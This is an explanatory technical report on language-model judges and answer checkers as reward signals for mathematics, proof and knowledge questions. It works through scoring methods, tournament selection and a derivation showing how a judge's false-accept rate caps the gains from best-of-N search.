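# Language models as reward models for open-ended mathematics and knowledge questions, and how judge errors limit the gains from search

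## What is a language-model judge, and when is one needed?

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and scores how likely the answer is to be right. People use judges to pick the best of several answers, to grade models on benchmarks, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The method began with school mathematics around 2021 and now extends to university science, written proofs and general knowledge.

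A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, shows what a language-model judge does. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports 200 attempts at the problem by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced. The answer was 1 in 124 attempts and 601, the correct answer, in only one. Someone without the answer key would probably take the most common answer and be wrong. The researchers gave each attempt back to the same model, asked it many times whether the attempt was correct, and used the share of "correct" verdicts as the attempt's score. The 601 attempt scored 98%, an attempt with another answer scored 76%, and no attempt ending in 1 scored above 36%, so choosing the highest score gave the right answer. This example was hand-picked, but it shows that a model that solved a problem only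 once in 200 attempts could still recognise the correct solution. Judge-guided search depends on this difference between producing a solution and recognising one.

### The terms, with one table of counts

The generator is the model that writes the attempts, and each complete attempt is a candidate. The judge is a model that reads candidates and scores them. In the AIME example, one model was both generator and judge. A checker is a program that decides correctness by a fixed rule, such as matching a final answer against a key, running unit tests on code, or verifying a formal proof. A reference answer is a known correct answer, solution or marking scheme that the judge reads alongside the candidate. Researchers call both judges and checkers "verifiers", which causes much confusion because the two make different mistakes.

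The remaining terms are ratios of counts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates for one question and a judge accepts or rejects each.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong candidates | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The base rate, *p*, is the probability that one candidate is correct: 200/1,000, or 0.2. The true accept rate, *t*, is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, 180/200 = 0.9 (many papers call it recall). The false accept rate, *f*, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 80/800 = 0.1. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

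precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 180/260 ≈ 0.69

Suppose wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one, and a judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Nearly a third of the candidates it accepts will still be wrong. Drawing more candidates from the same generator doesn't change that fraction, which is why the judge's precision limits the gains from search.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of *N* candidates is correct. If the candidates are drawn independently and each is correct with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so ten candidates at *p* = 0.2 give about 0.89. Coverage depends on the generator and not on the judge, which cannot select a correct answer if every candidate is wrong. If the true base rate on the AIME problem was 1 in 200 (a rough guess based on one success), 200 candidates would include a correct one only about 63% of the time,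 so a rerun of the experiment could easily have produced no correct answer for the judge to select.

### A short answer compared with a known one

Whether a judge is needed depends on what a candidate response can be compared with. The easiest case is a question with a short known answer, such as a number or a formula. A program can often check the response by extracting its final answer, converting it to a standard form, and testing whether it equals the known answer.

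Any of those steps can go wrong, usually causing the program to reject a correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a checker that rejected the answer 45° to a geometry problem whose key was π/4. They ran three popular checkers on answers from one strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to questions from four mathematics training sets and one general-science set. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checker rejected.

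| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Another model, GPT-4o, produced the labels behind these figures. It agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision was 0.98 or higher throughout, so a pass from one of these programs is good evidence that an answer is correct, but a fail on a science question is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Huang and colleagues also found that Math-Verify rejected more correct answers as the generator got stronger. They attributed this to hard questions that only strong models solve.

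*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the mathematics responses one checker rejected were correct. That is much higher than the figures in the table above, but it is a share of rejected responses, while those are shares of correct answers. In the invented example, the judge rejects 10% of correct candidates, but correct candidates make up under 3% of its rejections (20 of 740). The two shares can differ greatly, depending on what fraction of candidates are correct.

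Many of the failures have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker set-ups on known answers rewritten in ways that could not change their meaning. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For Math-Verify in its default configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures; a full stop after the formula could be enough. One set-up also accepted wrong answers. Because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, and it accepted every off-by-one answer from that size upwards. Real models do not produce such rewrites in these proportions, so the percentages do not estimate error rates in use, but they do show how strongly a checker's results depend on settings that papers seldom report.

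Better string handling would fix the errors caused by full stops, but it would help less with answers whose equality takes some mathematics to see. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers in the form of equations, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They collected cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was given the reference answer, and asked people to decide which was right. In the 168 cases on which the annotators agreed, o3 was right 94.05% of the time and Math-Verify 5.95%. These figures don't measure how often either one errs overall, because the team selected only disagreements, with equal numbers in each direction. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 answers in this set and wrongly accepted 88, which complicates the view that such checkers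 are strict but rarely accept a wrong answer.

Whether a question needs a language-model judge depends about as much on the form of its answer as on its subject. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of the program Math-Verify at 83.6% on numbers, 72.0% on algebraic expressions, 19.4% on multiple-choice answers and 8.6% on short text. Half the answers of each type were wrong, so guessing or rejecting everything would have scored 50%; the two lowest figures presumably count as errors the inputs on which Math-Verify returned no usable verdict. Several language models passed 90% on the same test when they could see the reference answer. Without it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90.01% to 73.95%. Much of the models' apparent skill at judging is skill at comparing an answer with a reference, which is harder or impossible in the two situations that follow.

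### A proof, with no answer to compare

A proof has no final number that a program can compare with a reference answer. Even when a problem does have a numerical answer, a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right number and pass the check.

A mechanical checker can be used here if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Lean, a proof assistant, tests every step of such a proof. The main risk is then a wrong translation. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that logged 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them, with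 a precision of 84.5%. Although the proof checking was sound, that precision is well short of the near-certainty people associate with formal proof.

Only a judge can grade a proof written in ordinary prose. A reference solution or marking scheme can help, but a valid proof may use a different approach from the reference solution, so the judge has to follow the argument and find any gaps.

### A knowledge question whose answer nobody has at hand

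The last situation is a factual question, in law or biology for example, from someone who does not know the answer. A checker could easily compare a response with an answer key, but no key is available when the question is asked, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge. A bare factual claim is also harder to judge than a mathematical solution because it has much less for the judge to rework than a written calculation does.

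Researchers test language-model judges on questions with known answers, which they withhold from the judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave judges 2,347 mathematics problems and 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on subjects from the sciences to the humanities, then used the withheld answers to grade the judges. This design is sensible and hard to improve on, but it measures accuracy only on questions that somebody could already answer, so applying the results to open questions means extrapolating.

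### What search does with the scores

Search, in the broad sense, is any procedure that uses extra computation to produce candidates and uses scores to decide what to keep. In best-of-*N*, the generator writes *N* candidates and the procedure returns the one with the highest score, as in the AIME example. Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first whose score clears a threshold, so it uses little computation on an easy question but may reach the computation limit on a hard one.

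Tree search uses the judge's scores before a solution is complete. The generator proposes several next steps, the judge scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This saves work on hopeless attempts but makes judging harder, because the judge must estimate whether an incomplete argument can still lead to a good solution. In repeated revision, the judge identifies problems in a candidate solution and the generator rewrites it, until the judge accepts it or the budget runs out.

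All of these leave the generator unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the same scores to alter it. In the common recipe that Gupta and Joshi describe, the generator writes a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a score, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A false acceptance during search spoils one answer, but during training it rewards whatever produced the mistake, so the generator may learn to produce more of it.

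### From trained verifiers to reasoning models

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced a method that later work followed. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the key, and trained a second model to predict that label. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model rated most likely to be correct. This improved performance about as much as making the model that generated the solutions 30 times larger would have. But because the labels were based on answer matching, solutions that reached the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning, were still labelled correct.

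Two years later the training step looked optional, as researchers began to prompt a general model to grade answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented the method and found that judges graded mathematics badly because they did not have the correct answers. Its proposed remedy was to have the judge solve the problem first, then grade with its own solution as a reference. That solution may be wrong, so the remedy helps only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem.

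Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, returned to training the judge, but had it write out a check of the solution before answering yes or no. The probability of "yes" is the score. In one of their examples, two of the streaming services a man buys cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The candidate solution treats $10 as the price of both and gets $8 instead of $16. A verifier of the 2021 type scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the correct $16, found the mismatch and scored it 0.0015.

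Since then, reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, have taken over much of the role, often with no special training as judges. In the 168 disputed cases that Aggarwal and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, agreed with the human annotators 92.26% of the time. CompassVerifier, a purpose-built verifier eight times its size, agreed 91.66% of the time, and a smaller purpose-built one 82.74%. The test covered only disputed cases and only the task of comparing answers with a reference, so it does not show that special training is useless. The same team then trained its own judges, first rewarding a reasoning model for verdicts that matched known labels and then using its comparisons between candidates as the reward for a generator. Judges trained on that generator's own output worked better as a source of reward than judges that were only prompted,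 including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

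## How does a model turn a candidate answer into a score?

Researchers use about half a dozen procedures to turn a judge's text into scores that a search can use to rank candidates. The choice of procedure affects how much compute the scoring takes and how often two candidates tie.

A short proof will serve as an example. The claim is that if *n* is odd, then *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8. Suppose a generator writes:

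1. Let *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. Then *n*² − 1 = 4*k*² + 4*k* = 4*k*(*k* + 1).
3. This number is divisible by 4 and by 2, so it is divisible by 4 × 2 = 8.

Step 3 is wrong because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 2 but not by 8. The correct argument is that either *k* or *k* + 1 is even, which supplies the missing factor of 2. Suppose a second candidate has the same first two steps and this correct third step. Both proofs reach a true conclusion, so only a judge that follows the reasoning can tell them apart. The scores below for these two proofs are invented.

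In the table, *n* is now the number of candidates and *m* is the number of times the judge reads each one.

| Procedure | What comes out | When candidates tie | Judge calls | Search that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then yes or no | A verdict, or the share of "yes" over *m* runs | Always, if one run gives both the same verdict; less often with more runs | *nm* | Rejection sampling; best-of-*N* if *m* is large |
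| Probability of "yes" | A number from 0 to 1 | Almost never | *nm*, often with *m* = 1 | Rejection sampling, best-of-*N*, tree search |
| Mark out of 10 | A whole number, or an average | Often with one run | *nm* | Rejection sampling, best-of-*N* |
| Marking scheme | A points total | Often, because few totals are possible | *nm*, or more with one call per criterion | Best-of-*N*, repeated revision |
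| Step scores | One number per step | Rarely, if the scores are probabilities | One per step of each candidate | Tree search; best-of-*N* after combining the steps |
| Comparison | A winner, with no score | Never in a knockout; when wins are equal if all pairs meet | *n* − 1 for a knockout, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for all pairs | Best-of-*N* |

### A verdict and its probability

The simplest procedure asks the model to check the solution in writing and finish with a yes or no. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) gives a typical prompt for contest mathematics. It tells the model to check the calculations, then the logic, then whether the solution is complete, and to end with a one-word judgment. A single verdict is enough for rejection sampling, but it doesn't rank the accepted candidates, so best-of-*N* uses the share of "yes" verdicts over several runs, as in the AIME example. If the model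 notices the gap in the flawed proof in seven of ten runs, that proof scores 0.3. The correct proof might score 0.9.

A single verdict can also give a finer score than "yes" or "no". Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A program with access to these probabilities can rank a "yes" with probability 0.95 above a "yes" with probability 0.55, even though the two look identical in the text.

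The model can give this probability straight after the question, which takes very little compute, or after writing a critique, in which case the probability mostly reflects what the critique happened to find. The probability of "yes" is very low after a critique that calls step 3 invalid, but usually high after one that misses the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the probability over 32 critiques of each solution. On a school problem about the percentage of a songwriter's time spent editing, a solution that divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours averaged 0.25. A solution with a small algebra mistake averaged 0.44, so a search that accepted anything above 0.4 would have accepted it.

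### How a generative verifier learns

Zhang and colleagues trained models to give such verdicts. These models differ less from the older kind of reward model than they first appear to.

The older kind of reward model is a language model whose text output is ignored. After the model processes a solution, a program reads one of its internal values and converts it to a score *r* between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log *r* for correct solutions and −log(1 − *r*) for wrong ones.

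A generative verifier is trained on the same labelled solutions, written as ordinary text. Each example contains the question, the solution, the words "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right reply. Training minimises −log *P*(Yes) for correct solutions and −log *P*(No) for wrong ones, which is the same next-token prediction objective used in pretraining. Because there are only two possible replies, this loss has almost the same form as a discriminative verifier's. The practical difference is that the generative verifier can write a critique before it replies.

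Training a verifier to write critiques requires examples. Zhang and colleagues showed Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, a correct solution to each problem and had it critique candidate answers. They kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the known label. They left the correct solution out of the training text because the verifier would not have one when judging new answers. They also trained the verifier to imitate correct solutions, which had a quarter of the critiques' weight in training for school mathematics. This improved its judging, though too many solutions made it worse.

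Without critiques, the generative verifier did about as well as the number-only model or slightly better, as their similar losses would suggest. With critiques, choosing among 32 candidates raised accuracy on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had been trained only on much easier problems. On college mathematics questions, the same method raised accuracy from 47.6% to 56.1%. The number-only model reached 53.0% on those questions, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 73% to 93.4% on the school problems of GSM8K, used 16 candidates rather than 32.

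These figures are out of date, since the verifiers had at most 9 billion parameters and much stronger models have replaced the generator. However, the method still needs far more compute than a model that outputs only a number. With 32 critiques for each of 32 candidates, one question takes 1,024 judge calls, while the number-only model needs 32 much shorter ones.

### Marks out of ten

A judge can also give a mark, say from 0 to 10. Suppose it assigns the following probabilities to the possible marks for the two example proofs.

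| Mark | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely mark | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Correct proof | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.3 |

If the program keeps only the most likely mark, the proofs tie at 8. The expected mark, which weights each possible mark by its probability, separates them easily. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score maps very different distributions to the same number. Averaging the printed marks from many sampled runs approximates the expected mark but requires extra calls.

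*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how common such ties are on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with a known better one, using a scale from 1 to 9. When the score was the most likely mark, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected mark favoured the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the discarded probabilities carried information. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties, since marks from 1 to 99 raised GPT-4o's rate to 20% and lowered Llama's to 24%.

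Wang and colleagues also found that writing a short explanation before the mark narrowed the distribution of marks. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Expected marks were usually more accurate without the explanation, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose gains came from critiques. But many of the RewardBench pairs concern chat and safety, and Wang and colleagues used one brief explanation, while Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 critiques from a trained verifier. For a proof whose error appears only when someone reworks a step, writing a critique probably improves accuracy more than the narrower distribution reduces it.

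### Marks against a scheme

A marking scheme, or rubric, lists what earns points. Olympiad proofs usually receive 0 to 7 points. A scheme for the example might give two points for the substitution, two for the factorisation and three for showing that *k*(*k* + 1) is even, so the flawed proof would score 4 out of 7.

Partial credit describes a flawed proof more fairly than a bare "no", but it may not help a search find a correct one. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), two open models chose the best of 8 or 16 proofs. Seven-point marks were not consistently better than yes-or-no verdicts for picking a correct proof, though they were better for picking the least bad proof when none was correct. Partial credit may therefore suit repeated revision, where a half-finished proof is worth keeping.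 Showing the judge a reference proof or a marking scheme did not improve selection, and one of the two models did worse with both.

### A score for each step

A judge can score each step of a solution as it is written. In the example, the steps might get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes ranking finished solutions by the product of their step scores, here 0.29. But multiplication penalises longer solutions even if every step is sound. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a stricter rule that accepted a proof only if every step passed. A larger share of the accepted proofs were correct, but the rule rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell.

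Step scores are most useful in tree search. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether the reasoning so far was correct. The score was the probability of the model's reply, made negative if the reply was "no". A barely favoured "yes" therefore scores about +0.5 and a barely favoured "no" about −0.5. This scoring keeps the order of two partial solutions but can distort an average over several.

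Beam search, the simplest version, keeps the best *W* partial solutions, writes *b* continuations of each, scores them all and again keeps the best *W*. With *W* = *b* = 4 and 20 steps, that takes about 320 judge calls, where scoring 16 finished solutions once takes 16. A branch that beam search drops is gone for good. Monte Carlo tree search can return to one. It gives each partial solution a priority equal to the average score found beneath it plus a bonus for having had few visits:

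priority = average score + *c*√(log(visits to parent) / (own visits + 1))

The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The search tree can grow exponentially with depth, so Xu and colleagues cap the number of partial solutions kept at each step. On the example proof, either kind of search could keep the first two steps, which are correct, and replace only the third.

### Comparing candidates

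A judge can also read two candidates together and pick the better one, instead of scoring each separately. The two example proofs differ only in step 3, so reading them side by side shows the judge where to look. But the judge has to pick a winner even if every candidate is wrong, so a comparison can't determine when rejection sampling should stop.

A knockout eliminates one candidate per comparison, so finding a winner among *n* candidates takes *n* − 1 comparisons. Comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With 64 candidates, a knockout takes 63 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 2,016. Wang and colleagues run each comparison in both orders because models tend to favour an answer in a particular position, which doubles the count. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which concerns programming contests, uses a method between a knockout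 and comparing every pair. It compares each group of similar programs with a fixed number of random opponents, in random order, and ranks the groups by wins. If each of *n* groups has *g* matches, the total is *ng*/2.

Toshniwal and colleagues' method, GenSelect, compares up to 16 candidates in one call and picks the best. Choosing among 64 candidates therefore takes five calls in two rounds, while comparing them in pairs takes 63 calls in six rounds. They tested GenSelect on 256 contest problems, with the open model QwQ-32B as both generator and judge.

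| Way of choosing among 64 candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 68.4% |
| Yes-or-no judging, one candidate at a time | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, run once | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, most common choice of eight runs | 73.4% |
| Perfect choice | 85.2% |

The gap between 69.1% and 72.1% is about eight problems. The paper attributes it to models being better at comparing solutions than at scoring them. Information about which answer is most popular can't be the main reason. The prompt includes an instruction to group the solutions by final answer, so a 16-way comparison does reveal the most popular one, but comparing two at a time gave the same 72.1%, and a pair reveals almost nothing about popularity.

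The advantage is less clear for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues compared an all-pairs tournament with a judge that scored each proof 32 times, and neither won consistently. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems, and just 14 of those had a correct proof among the candidates, so a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. For 8 proofs, the tournament took 28 judge calls and repeated scoring took 256. The tournament needs more calls than repeated scoring only when there are more than 65 candidates.

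For larger pools they combined the two methods, using knockout comparisons to narrow the pool and then scoring each survivor repeatedly. With 256 proofs, narrowing the pool to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and scoring each of those 16 proofs 32 times takes another 512 calls, for a total of 752. Scoring all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

Comparing candidates also makes training simpler. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that when a model is trained to select from fixed candidates, the trainer can label every candidate beforehand, so the model's choices need no new checking. Training a model to merge candidates usually requires checking each new answer it produces.

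### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine several of these ideas without training a judge. The model reads two candidates, analyses them and gives each a mark on a 20-level scale. The program then takes the expected mark from the token probabilities and averages it over repeated runs and over separate criteria, such as whether the attempt meets every requirement. After rescaling the results to run from 0 to 1, it converts the difference between two candidates into a share of a win:

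*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

Because the scores differ by at most 1, this share of a point ranges from 0.27 for the largest possible loss to 0.73 for the largest possible win. The tournament therefore works much like an average of score differences.

To avoid comparing all pairs, the method first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares every candidate with the *k* leaders. This takes at most *n* + *k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 candidates and three leaders, that is at most 74, compared with 190 for all pairs. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the method reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for all pairs and an average of 52.6% for a single attempt.

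The paper emphasizes ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied 26.7% of the time when it judged pairs of attempts at these tasks with whole-number marks, and never when the program used expected marks. But breaking a tie helps only if it favors the right candidate. In one example pair, a 1–5 judge tied in 88 of 100 runs and was right in the other 12. Expected marks on the same scale were right in 69 runs and wrong in 31, and the 20-level scale was right in 77. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have been right in about 56 runs, so using the probabilities helped in this case.

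Expected marks show less benefit in a broader test. GPT-5.5 gave marks from 1 to 10 and scored the correct attempt strictly higher in 74.9% of pairs, with 10.9% tied. Because its public interface does not reveal token probabilities, Kwok and colleagues passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and took expected marks from that model. This raised the figure to 80.1%, but breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have given about 80.4%. The same holds with 16 runs per pair. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that written reasoning narrows the distribution of marks, so taking the expected mark helps less.

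The results for the whole method are better than that comparison suggests. In the table, HMMT is another high-school mathematics contest.

| Method | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Judge scoring one candidate at a time | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Earlier pairwise method | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 90.0% | 73.3% |

An ordinary judge could achieve more than half of each gain. On HMMT, the earlier pairwise method did equally well but used 50% more comparisons. On Terminal-Bench V2, selecting among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured a little over a third of the possible gain.

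### Reading the generator's activations

All the scorers so far read the candidate's text, but another kind reads hidden states, the lists of numbers a generator computes internally as it writes each token. Because the generator has already computed these numbers, scoring the candidate takes almost no extra computation and no further call to a language model.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, compute a reward *r* and a weight *g* between 0 and 1 for every token, each as a weighted sum of the hidden states. The solution's score is the weighted average Σ*gr* / Σ*g*. They trained the scorer, which has about 270,000 parameters, on 6,000 questions with eight labelled solutions each. Using it to choose among 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best text-reading reward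 model they tried, which has 7.5 billion parameters, reached 53.4%. On GSM8K, the scorer's lead over the best text-reading model was only 0.6 points, averaged over three generators and three pool sizes. The competing models did not write critiques, so these results don't show how the method compares with a modern reasoning judge.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reads the hidden states only at the ends of reasoning steps and ranks candidates with a network of about 2 million parameters. It matched or beat a text-reading scorer of 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and test set. Scorers that read hidden states need access to the generator's internals, which companies rarely give for closed models, and each scorer is trained on one generator's states. They also depend on the generator's representation of whether it is right. If the generator treats "divisible by 4 and by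 2" as proof of divisibility by 8, its hidden states may contain little sign of the error.

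## Why does the judge's error rate cap the gain from search?

If a generator has any chance of answering a question correctly, repeated sampling will eventually produce a correct answer. It will also keep producing wrong answers that the judge accepts. Correct and incorrect accepted answers accumulate in a fixed proportion, so extra candidates eventually stop raising the success rate. The rate levels off at the precision ceiling, which is the judge's precision on that question (the share of accepted answers that are correct).

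### The formula for one question

The generator writes *N* independent candidates for a single question with base rate *p*. The judge's true accept rate *t* and false accept rate *f* do not depend on *N*. The search returns one accepted candidate at random. If the judge rejects every candidate, the search returns nothing and counts as a failure.

The derivation needs two probabilities for a single candidate:

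*a* = *tp* (the candidate is correct and the judge accepts it)

*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) (the judge accepts it, right or wrong)

The judge rejects all *N* candidates with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Because the candidates are independent, an accepted one is correct with probability *a*/*s*, regardless of how many others the judge accepted. A random choice among them is therefore correct with the same probability. Multiplying the two gives

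P(success) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches *a*/*s*, which is the judge's precision. The hypothetical judge from the start of this report, with *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, has *a* = 0.18 and *s* = 0.26.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
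| 8 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

With 16 candidates, at least one is almost certainly correct, yet the search still returns a wrong answer or none about 31% of the time. Adding another 48 candidates barely lowers that rate.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula in a way that also covers several generators. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time *u* between 0 and 1 and has the search return the first arrival the judge accepts, which is equivalent to choosing at random among the accepted candidates. A candidate that arrives at time *u* succeeds if it is correct and accepted, which has probability *a*, and if no other accepted candidate arrived earlier, which has probability (1 − *su*)^(*N* − 1). Summing over the *N* candidates and integrating over *u* gives the formula above.

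Now suppose a share *w* of the candidates comes from model A and the rest from model B. The same argument gives a ceiling of

(*wa*_A + (1 − *w*)*a*_B) / (*ws*_A + (1 − *w*)*s*_B)

This value always lies between the two models' ceilings, so on any one question, adding a second model can't raise the ceiling above that of the better model alone. Mixing can still help over a set of questions if each model is better on some of them.

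In the first row of the table, where there is only one candidate, the judge lowers success from 0.20 to 0.18 because it sometimes rejects a correct answer. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, discarding any fix that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. False rejections matter most when there are few candidates. With many candidates, the search can still succeed after the judge rejects some correct answers, and false acceptances limit the gain.

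Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated this bound early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and applied it to replacing a stronger model with many samples from a weaker one. If the stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weaker model's accuracy among accepted attempts, no amount of sampling from the weaker model will close the gap. In the example above, a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt beats any number of samples from the weaker model.

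The experiments used programming problems, with a short set of unit tests as the verifier and a longer set to determine which solutions were actually correct. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Those models are now old, and the experiments used unit tests rather than language-model judges, but the inequality holds for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

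### How low the false accept rate has to be

The ceiling is easier to understand in odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong):

odds at the ceiling = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

The generator sets the starting odds, and the judge multiplies them by *t*/*f*. In the example, multiplying starting odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. On a harder question with *p* = 0.01, the same judge raises the odds from 1 to 99 to only 1 to 11, so the ceiling is 0.08. To reach a ceiling of 0.9 on that question, the judge would have to multiply the odds by 891, which requires a false accept rate of about 0.001 if *t* stays at 0.9.

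The next table gives the ceiling for several combinations, all with *t* = 0.9.

| Base rate | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

A false accept rate of 1% is excellent for a question that the generator answers correctly one time in five, but if the generator is correct only one time in a thousand, the search returns a wrong answer more than 90% of the time. People tend to want large searches for these harder questions, since easy ones don't need many samples.

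Two judges with the same overall accuracy can have different ceilings. Suppose researchers test two judges on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The strict judge accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while the lenient judge accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Both are right 75% of the time. But when a sampled answer has a 20% chance of being correct (*p* = 0.2), the strict judge's ceiling is 1 and the lenient judge's is 0.33.

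Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reached a formula that explains the difference. They treat sampling as the problem of moving probability from the generator's usual answers to the correct ones. For a search that samples until the judge accepts, with no restriction on how far its output may depart from the generator's, their result rearranges to

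gain over a single attempt = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*

The difference *t* − *f* (Youden's index) is 0.5 for both judges. But the strict judge accepts only 10% of all candidates and the lenient one accepts 60%, so the gain is six times as large with the strict judge (0.80 against 0.13). Search with the strict judge also takes more computation, because it has to generate an average of 10 candidates to get one accepted, compared with 1.7 for the lenient judge.

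*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which combines many unreliable verifiers into one score, also concludes that as the number of candidates grows, a verifier's precision matters more than the share of correct answers it catches.

Real judges can be closer to the lenient judge. Iyengar analysed how eight language-model judges from 2025 or earlier graded answers by Llama-3.1-70B to 500 problems from MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a question with a base rate of 0.2 would have a ceiling of 0.31. Current judges may do much better, but a high acceptance rate for correct answers would not by itself show that.

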